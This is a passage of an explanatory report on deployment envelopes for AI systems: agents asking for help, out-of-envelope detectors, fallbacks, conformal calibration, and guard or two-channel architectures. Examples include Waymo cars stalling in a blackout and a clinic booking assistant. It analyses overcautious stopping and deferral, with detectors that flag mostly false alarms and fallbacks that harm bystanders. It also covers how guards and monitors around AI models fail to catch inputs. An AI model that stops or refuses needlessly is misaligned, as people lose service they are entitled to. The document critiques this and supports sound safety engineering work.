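Agents also struggled with this on two other benchmarks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask for it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning problems such as assigning nurses to shifts. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 percent of tasks when information was missing, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts.

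Asking more questions would not necessarily solve this. Tang and colleagues planted some facts that changed the best plan and others, in similar wording, that did not. The models' questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not, so the models were only slightly more likely to uncover a fact if it mattered.

Training may help. *HiL-Bench* reports that rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for asking when it needed to, and not otherwise, improved its questions and its results. The gains carried over to other domains, which is some evidence that the skill generalizes.

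### What an agent that asks can guarantee

Theorists have asked what an agent could achieve if it were good at noticing unfamiliar situations. Such an agent still could not learn by trying everything, because some errors cannot be undone. An untried action may lead to lasting success or lasting disaster, and the agent cannot tell which from its own experience.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can learn from a mentor instead. At each of *T* steps, it sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps. As *T* grows, the researchers want this chance to approach the mentor's and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for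 help to approach zero.

This requires some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. The researchers assume "local generalization". Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe on input *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action on *x*. Then for any two inputs *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again, and it becomes less reliable as the situations become less similar.

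Even this is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. With *L* = 1, the rule above allows an average risk of 1 in 40,000 for each wrong action. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100 percent. Plaut and colleagues prove in general that an agent that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

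The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs do not concentrate too heavily in small regions. At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks a policy from the set, favoring those that have agreed with the mentor so far. Now and then it asks the mentor at random in order to update these preferences.
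2. It takes the action that the policy proposes and looks for the most similar past input on which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that input is too far away, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts.

Learning which policies to favor limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the fraction of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks like *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of measurements that describe an input. With one measurement and a million steps, the bound is one step in ten. With ten measurements, it is 72 percent of steps, and reaching one in ten would take 10^42 steps. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might need less help in practice.

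In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that cannot start again and whose actions affect the situations they meet later. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point, so an agent that makes a disastrous mistake early cannot count as successful just by doing as well as possible afterwards. The agent's average performance still approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less often over time.

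### What the theorems assume

Both results depend on measuring how similar two situations are. Plaut writes that the algorithm has to measure this perfectly, which he calls unrealistic. In effect, the theorems show what an agent could do if it had a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

In CoinRun, whether this works depends on how distance is measured. If the distance between two scenes depends mainly on the background and the platforms, a level with a moved coin is very close to a training level. The agent would then not ask, and copying its training behavior would take it to the wall. A suitable distance would have to treat the coin's position as important, but nothing in the agent's training made it important.

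The mentor also has to be available and almost always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that if no such mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Liaw and Plaut drop the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). As Plaut describes the model, the agent can either follow its trained policy or abstain. It follows the policy in situations close to familiar ones, unless it has enough evidence that doing so goes badly there, and always abstains in situations far from them. Abstaining always has a payoff of exactly zero, so the model assumes that a harmless fallback exists.

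### Why the fallback has to generalize

Restricting a system to its envelope makes it safer only if the fallback does less harm than the task model would have done. The fallback has to work in whatever situation triggers it, including situations nobody foresaw, so "stopping is safe" is also a claim about new cases.

The earlier formula for failures on outside inputs, *q* × *a* × *r*, multiplied the share of inputs that fall outside, the share of those that the detector accepts, and the task model's failure rate on them. It left out failures of the fallback. If the fallback goes badly on a fraction *s* of the outside inputs that the detector rejects, the total becomes

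*q* × [*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*].

With a perfect detector, *a* is 0 and the total is *q* × *s*. If *s* is as large as *r*, even perfect detection does not lower the total. Developers can test the fallback in situations they have thought of, but they have no more data on *s* than on *r* for unforeseen ones.

They may still have good reasons to expect *s* to be small. A fallback is usually simpler than the task, and a system that does nothing often leaves things as they were. If the camera that inspects welds stops, a person can look at the part instead, whatever was wrong with the image. This reasoning is weaker when the system is partway through a task or when other people depend on it. The agent could have stopped safely before it cancelled the flight, but not afterwards.

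Suppose the patient writes to the appointment assistant about her chest pain at seven on a Friday evening. The detector correctly flags the message as more than a plain request to reschedule and puts it in the receptionist's queue, where it stays until Monday. The patient may be worse off than with a system that had moved her appointment and told her to call an ambulance if the pain continued. The practice could easily fix this by adding emergency advice to every automatic reply outside office hours, but somebody has to anticipate the problem first.

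### Handing over and pulling over

An automated car that reaches the edge of its operational design domain can hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a stop, but it has to keep driving until either is complete. If the driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the road, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in conditions the system has just classified as outside its domain.

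Pulling over raises the same problem. The European rules require the car to stop in the safest place possible, but to find that place it has to see the road and steer. If it is stopping because its cameras have failed or the street looks like nothing in its training data, it may be unable to tell a hard shoulder from a cycle lane. The requirement to anticipate exits from its domain helps with gradual changes such as nightfall, because the car can stop before it leaves the domain, but not with sudden ones.

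Stopping can also be safe for the car but not for everyone else. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across about a third of the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) cites a local newspaper's account of cars blocking intersections and making the gridlock worse. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that the driver picking him up had to swerve through them.

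Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), shows that the situation was partly foreseen. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. The account does not give the number of cars that were waiting or how long they waited.

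Pausing was reasonable for each car by itself, because a single car that stops for a few seconds at a dark traffic light causes little trouble. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. It failed when a larger outage triggered it in many cars at the same time.

A simple queue with invented figures shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, they keep up. At 12, the backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the latest will wait 12 minutes. Any fallback that relies on people has a similar limit. In effect, the fallback has its own envelope, and the limit here was the number of cars that needed it at once, so a test of one car at one dark intersection would not have found it.

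Waymo responded by making its cars request confirmation less often. It introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and it is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported the change. The change may well be right, since the company has data from thousands of dark signals. But it relies more on the task model and less on the fallback, and it prepares the fleet for power cuts rather than for other kinds of events that affect every car at once.

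### How many alarms are false

If inputs from outside the envelope are rare, a system that stops whenever it is in doubt will mostly stop unnecessarily. Suppose it receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 fall outside the envelope, and its detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the inputs inside. The system will stop correctly 95 times and unnecessarily 4,995 times.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
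|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the envelope | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged inputs are actually outside the deployment envelope. At two minutes each, a person would need about 170 hours to check all 5,090.

The person may also become less careful, because about 53 of every 54 flags are false alarms. If they overlook a tenth of the 95 real cases, another 9 or 10 get through, roughly twice as many as the detector missed.

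To make half of the flags genuine, the developers would have to cut the false rejection rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. With the same detector, they can do this only by raising the threshold for a flag, which would usually let more outside inputs through.

Whether stopping this often is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary stop does. Suppose the task model would have failed on half of the 95 outside inputs that the detector caught, and the fallback handles all of them well. The detector then prevents about 48 failures but causes 4,995 unnecessary stops, or about 105 for each failure prevented. Stopping does more good than harm only if an unnecessary stop is less than about a hundredth as harmful as a failure.

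The medical practice easily meets this condition if the failures are missed heart attacks and an unnecessary stop makes a patient wait an hour for an ordinary booking. A car may not meet it if each unnecessary stop blocks a junction. The condition is harder to meet if the fallback also goes badly in some cases outside the envelope, because the detector then prevents fewer failures.

Asking a question before stopping can improve these figures. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents should be able to ask for clarification or request permission for a risky action, as well as quit. The assistant could respond to each flagged message by asking whether the patient has any new or worrying symptoms, and pass only some of the replies to the receptionist. If this second check cleared 90 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real cases, she would read about 590 messages instead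 of 5,090, but missed cases would rise from 5 to about 10. The question also works only for dangers that the patient recognizes as symptoms, and somebody at the practice has to think of asking it.

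## Is a boundary detector easier to verify than good behavior?

The medical practice can measure one of its detector's error rates before it switches the assistant on. It can run its thousands of ordinary booking messages through the detector and count how many go to the receptionist unnecessarily. To count false acceptances, it needs messages from outside the envelope, and nobody has collected the most worrying kinds.

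More booking messages would not help. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts just one kind of outside message. Its false acceptance rate next month could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on what share of the outside messages are of that kind. Developers can limit this rate only by assuming something about the outside messages or by showing that everything the detector accepts is inside. Dietterich (2025) writes of detectors for images, in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty."

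### Setting a threshold with inside examples

Conformal calibration is a standard way to limit false rejections, and it set the threshold in the kernel rule for aircraft data. It works with any detector that gives stranger inputs higher scores.

1. Build the detector and make no further changes to it.
2. Score some inside messages that played no part in building it. Suppose there are nine, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.46.
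3. Use the highest of these scores, 0.46, as the threshold, and reject any new message that scores above it.

As with the kernel rule, a tenth inside message from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a 10 percent chance of scoring highest and being rejected. With 19 calibration messages, that chance would be 5 percent.

These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the practice might have drawn. With nine messages, the detector's actual false rejection rate has a 13 percent chance of being above 20 percent. A larger set makes this less likely.

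Suppose the request for a poem scores 0.90, the booking in an untested language 0.55 and the chest pain message 0.22. The detector rejects the first two but accepts the chest pain message, which scores as less strange than three of the nine ordinary messages. None of these three scores affected the threshold. Even if the detector ignored the messages and assigned scores at random, calibration would keep false rejections at 10 percent, but the detector would miss 90 percent of outside messages.

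### A calibrated gate for language models

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to services built on language models, such as a shop assistant that tracks orders and handles returns. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small linear classifier on the model's activations, using requests inside the deployment envelope and a sample of requests outside it. It uses activations from the layer that best separates the two groups, then sets the threshold using only the inside requests.

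With a false-rejection target of ε and *M* calibration requests, the gate rejects a new inside request with probability at most ε + 1/(*M* + 1). For a target of 5 percent and 199 requests, the limit is 5.5 percent. There is no corresponding limit for outside requests, so Li and colleagues measure how many the gate catches.

They tested several small, older models on six kinds of boundary. The table shows the percentage of test requests that the gate rejected when it used the linear classifier and when it instead used distance from the inside examples.

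| Inside requests | Test requests | Rejected, linear | Rejected, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text for translation | 100 | 100 |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94 | 92 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40 | 0 |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 4 | 18 |
| 38 kinds of banking request | Rewordings of inside requests | 13 | 100 |
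| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6 | 5 |

The same calibration procedure produced gates that ranged from catching every outside request to catching almost none. On the finest boundary, between kinds of banking request, the linear gate rejected 4 percent of outside requests, about the same share as it would reject of inside requests. In a separate comparison on the same banking collection, a linear gate ranked outside requests above inside ones 96 percent of the time. The outside examples used in training may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues note that the gate's power depends on how well those examples represent what it receives later.

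The limit on false rejections also depends on an assumption, that new requests come from the same source as the calibration requests. The rewordings broke it. A language model had rephrased 500 banking requests without changing what the customer wanted, so a detector for purpose should have accepted them, but the distance version rejected them all because their source had changed. Developers can at least discover this kind of failure in use, because rejected customers reach a person who can see that their requests were ordinary.

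The researchers also designed a test for a whole stream of requests. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, rises after each rejection and falls after each acceptance. With one choice of settings, a rejection multiplies the total by 10 and an acceptance by about 0.53. If the gate rejects the stream no more often than inside traffic, the total has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The researchers therefore treat a total of 20 as a "certificate" that the stream differs from inside traffic.

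A stream of requests can receive the certificate even when the gate misses most outside requests. With the distance version, 76 percent of the streams of outside banking requests received one, although the gate let 82 percent of the individual requests through. An operator could use the test as a warning that the traffic has changed, but would need other evidence to tell what share of outside requests the gate misses.

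### What a clean test record proves

The obvious way to estimate the miss rate is to write messages from outside the envelope and test the detector on them. Suppose it catches all of 3,000 independent test messages. If its true miss rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of catching them all would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The practice can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent. After *n* independent tests without a miss, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

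This limit applies only to messages drawn the same way as the test messages. If the 3,000 test messages are requests for poems, prescriptions and bills, they provide no evidence about how the detector handles symptoms mentioned in passing. If one in ten real outside messages mentioned symptoms that way, and the detector missed them all, the true miss rate would be 10 percent, a hundred times the limit. Language models can have gaps this large, as Qwen-3 did when Lei and colleagues reworded their off-topic questions.

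The tests must also be independent. Rewording each of 30 messages a hundred times produces 3,000 tests, but the detector may handle all versions of a message the same way, which would leave only about 30 independent results.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call testing statistically valid if each case is as likely to appear in the tests as in real operation and there is a sound way to tell whether the system handled it correctly. They consider it feasible to show failure rates down to about one in 10,000 this way, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

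The practice could meet the first condition by testing on real messages. At 20 outside messages a day, it would need 150 days to collect 3,000, and someone would have to read 150,000 messages to find them. That reader would also have to recognize the chest pain message as outside. The result would apply to those five months and might not hold once a new illness or a change in the practice's services brought in new kinds of messages.

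### Leaving out whole categories

Developers can simulate unforeseen inputs by dividing their examples from outside the envelope into categories, building the detector without some of those categories, and testing it on the ones they left out. This test is harder than one that uses new examples of familiar categories. The model that Yunis and colleagues fine-tuned to accept only language tasks, for instance, did far worse on the harder test.

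The number of categories then matters more than the number of messages. Suppose the practice leaves out 20 categories with 150 messages each, and the detector catches all 3,000. This amounts to 20 tests of how the detector handles new categories. If new categories resemble a random draw from the same source as the 20, the practice can be 95 percent confident that the detector fails on fewer than 14 percent of them. Lowering that figure to 5 percent would take 59 categories without a failure.

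It is doubtful that new categories resemble the old ones, because somebody thought of all the old ones. People tend to list outside messages by topic, so the detector may be good at noticing a change of topic but could miss a symptom mentioned in the middle of a rescheduling request. Still, failing this test is strong evidence against a detector, and passing it is better evidence for one than a clean record on familiar categories.

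### A case where misses can be bounded

Developers can limit misses even without a labelled example of an outside input, if they have some information about the outside inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) considers a survey that uses photographs to count known insect species in freshwater samples. Some specimens will belong to species that the classifier was not trained on. The scientists have a clean set of photographs of known species and an unlabelled set that mixes known and unknown ones. They also know from experience roughly what share of a sample is unknown.

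As in conformal calibration, a detector gives every photograph a strangeness score. At any threshold, let *F*₀ be the share of inside cases that score at or below it, *F*ₐ the share of outside cases that do so, and *F*ₘ the share of the mixed set. If a fraction α of the mixed set is outside, then

*F*ₘ = (1 − α)*F*₀ + α*F*ₐ, and therefore *F*ₐ = (*F*ₘ − (1 − α)*F*₀)/α.

The scientists can measure *F*₀ and *F*ₘ directly, and *F*ₐ is the miss rate they want. Suppose α is 10 percent, so that 1,000 mixed cases include 900 inside cases and 100 outside cases. Suppose also that 98 percent of inside cases and 89.2 percent of mixed cases fall below the threshold. Then 892 of the mixed cases are below it. Of these, 882 are inside cases and the other 10 are outside cases, so the detector misses 10 percent of the outside cases.

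Liu and colleagues' algorithm calculates *F*ₐ at each possible threshold and picks the highest threshold with an acceptable estimated miss rate. The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, and a bad detector only causes more false alarms. Conformal calibration instead limits false alarms, and a bad detector causes more misses.

#### The data it needs

Because the formula divides by α, small measurement errors become large ones. If 89.7 percent of mixed cases were below the threshold in the example, instead of 89.2, the estimated miss rate would rise from 10 to 15 percent. The method therefore needs large samples. To keep the miss rate within ε of the target with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for the clean set and the mixed set each to contain more than

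½ × ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

cases. With α at 10 percent, a margin of five percentage points and 95 percent confidence, each set needs about 315,000. At the practice's 2 percent share of outside messages, each needs about 8.6 million, which is more than 23 years of its traffic.

The formula is pessimistic. In one experiment with artificial data, Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 98 percent of outside cases. They caught 97.5 percent on average when the share of outside cases was 10 percent and each set had 10,000 cases, but 71 percent when the share was 1 percent and each set had 100 cases.

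Knowing an upper limit on the outside share is enough, provided that outside cases do not tend to score lower than inside ones. But a loose limit leads to more false alarms. If the scientists in the example assumed a share of 12 percent, the formula would give a miss rate of about 25 percent instead of 10, and they would have to lower the threshold. In the experiments, overstating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

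The guarantee also requires future outside cases to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. Liu and colleagues write that this assumption suits an insect survey but not a setting with an adversary. PQ learning depends on unlabelled deployment inputs for a similar reason, and neither method's guarantee covers new kinds of input that appear later.

With this method, the practice could in principle learn that outside messages were getting through before anyone had identified one. But symptom messages may be too rare to stand out from the sampling error. Also, if staff overlooked a few symptom messages when they assembled the clean set, the calculation would treat such messages as inside.

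### Small, fixed and separate

So far, the statistics favor detectors only slightly. The engineering argument for them is stronger, because a detector can be much smaller than the task model, developers can leave it unchanged while they update the model, and a separate team can check it.

Bloomfield and Rushby build on this idea in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards", some of them conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to assure the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

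Suppose a learned planner drives a car at 30 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The car needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A guard can compare this distance with the gap ahead and brake if the gap is too short. Engineers can prove that a few lines of code perform this comparison correctly, whatever the planner does.

The guard still needs a measurement of the gap. Engineers may be able to analyse the whole guard if a radar measures the gap, but if a learned vision model has to distinguish a lorry from a shadow, the guard depends on a component as hard to verify as the planner. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A guard that detects the edge of an envelope has the same difficulty, because engineers must also assure the component that determines whether the car is inside it.

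*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) restricts machine learning to the sensor in its worked example. The guards need higher assurance than the sensor they protect, and adding machine learning to them might make their behavior unverifiable. This restriction is sensible where simple guards are adequate. For requests in ordinary language, a guard without machine learning may be too crude to be useful. However, Ball and colleagues' theorems suggest that a learned filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot be reliable in general.

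### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

A simple guard has another advantage, which Littlewood and Rushby work out for systems with two "channels", either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they have no faults, and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

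Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels underestimates how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that causes one channel to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail. Suppose a tenth of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on 1 percent of those and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure on one demand in a million. But even if the channels fail independently on the difficult demands, both fail on 1 percent of 1 percent of them, or one demand in 100,000 overall.

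Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by considering the probability that the simple channel can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Then the probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is at most *p*A × *p*B.

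The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. The proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system then fails exactly when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so for known values of *p*A and *p*B, a failure of the complex channel on one demand gives no information about whether the simple one is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the complex channel's probability of failing on a demand (*p*A) is one in 1,000 and the simple channel's probability of being imperfect (*p*B) is one in 100, the system's probability of failing on a demand is at most one in 100,000.

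Assessors never know these values exactly, and the channels may share a mistake, such as a wrong understanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes, which gives a total of about *C* + *p*A × *p*B. For systems like Sizewell B, they suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value of *C*.

An AI system with a boundary detector has a similar structure. If the fallback is safe, the system fails on a new input only when the task model mishandles the input and the detector accepts it. If the detector is a speed limit, engineers might be 99 percent sure that it has no faults, and the bound on the system's failure rate would then be a hundredth of the task model's failure rate.

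A learned detector does not benefit from this bound. Once tests show that it misses anything, it is certainly imperfect, so *p*B, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1 and the bound equals the task model's failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but a detector that misses one in ten messages from outside the envelope is not close to quasi-perfect.

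The common-cause term is also much harder to keep small when the envelope is meant to guard against the unforeseen. At Sizewell B, the two channels share a short list of critical safety requirements that engineers have examined at length. At the medical practice, developers who forgot about symptoms would leave them out of both the assistant's tests and the detector's specification. The detector could then meet that specification perfectly and still accept every message about symptoms.

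### When the misses coincide

Suppose the task model mishandles 5 percent of new inputs and the detector misses 10 percent of them. Of 1,000 new inputs, the model would mishandle 50 and the detector would miss 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, the detector misses 5 of the 50, and 0.5 percent of new inputs end in failure. If all 50 are among the 100 the detector misses, the failure rate is 5 percent. The detector then prevents no failures, although it still catches 90 percent of new inputs.

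The detector may well miss many of the inputs that the model handles badly. New inputs that differ obviously from the tests are the easiest to detect, but the model may handle many of them well, as it would the request for a poem. Both components miss the chest pain message because it looks like an ordinary booking. Such a shared cause is especially likely if the detector is the task model itself, or if developers trained both on the same data.

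The practice should therefore measure the detector's miss rate on the inputs the assistant mishandles, not only on outside inputs in general. If the detector misses 60 percent of those, failures come to 3 percent of new inputs, six times the figure for independent errors. Like any other test, this measurement covers only the inputs that somebody collected. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate a claim that such components fail independently.

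### What verifying good behavior would take

Testing the task model directly on new inputs also shows only how it behaves on those inputs. If a serious failure is very rare, even a perfectly representative test can take too long. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death, or more than 34,000 years for a single lorry.

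Dietterich proposes to examine the model between its tests. Developers would first collect training data that cover every scenario in the operational design domain. They would then take two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and find the largest gap between the model's output *f* and a straight line between the two examples:

the maximum, over α from 0 to 1, of |*f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − (α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂))|.

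Suppose a network controlling a vehicle's brakes applies 80 percent force when an obstacle is 10 metres away and 40 percent when it is 20 metres away. A straight line between those two points gives 60 percent at 15 metres. If the network applies only 10 percent there, the 50-point gap shows a dangerous dip that tests at 10 and 20 metres would have missed.

A small gap is reassuring only if the right output also changes smoothly between the examples. Dietterich warns that existing methods for computing the gap may not scale. The check also covers only inputs between neighbouring examples, but most new high-dimensional inputs lie outside the region that the training examples enclose. It is therefore more useful for verifying behavior inside a well-covered envelope than beyond it. Dietterich adds that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications,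 so there is no stated envelope to cover.

Verifying good behavior also requires a standard of correctness for every new case. A receptionist can decide in seconds whether a message needs a person's attention. To judge whether the assistant replied correctly to a patient with chest pain, the practice would need a doctor, and two doctors might disagree about the wording. If an agent takes 50 actions, somebody would have to judge the whole sequence. On this point, a detector is easier to verify, because each test takes less work and its result is less open to dispute.

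Some of that advantage disappears if the detector is meant to catch the model's errors, because the developers then need to know which answers are wrong. They would also have to check the detector again whenever they changed the model. A detector that only checks whether an input fits the system's intended purpose avoids both problems but may accept inputs that the model can't handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European traffic sign so rare that the model never learned it. The sign is inside the operational design domain, so a detector that followed the written domain perfectly would accept it.

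Unlike the task model, a detector can be made so strict that checking it for misses no longer requires guessing what inputs lie outside the envelope. The practice could accept only messages that exactly match a few fixed sentences, such as "Please move my appointment on Thursday to Monday", with dates chosen from a menu, and send every other message to the receptionist. Anyone could then read the list and confirm that no accepted message can mention a symptom.

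The rule's only drawback is false rejections, which the practice can measure in advance. If 30 percent of the 980 ordinary messages a day fit the fixed sentences, the receptionist would receive the other 686, along with the 20 outside messages. The practice could then add sentences one at a time, check each by reading it, and count how many fewer messages reach her.
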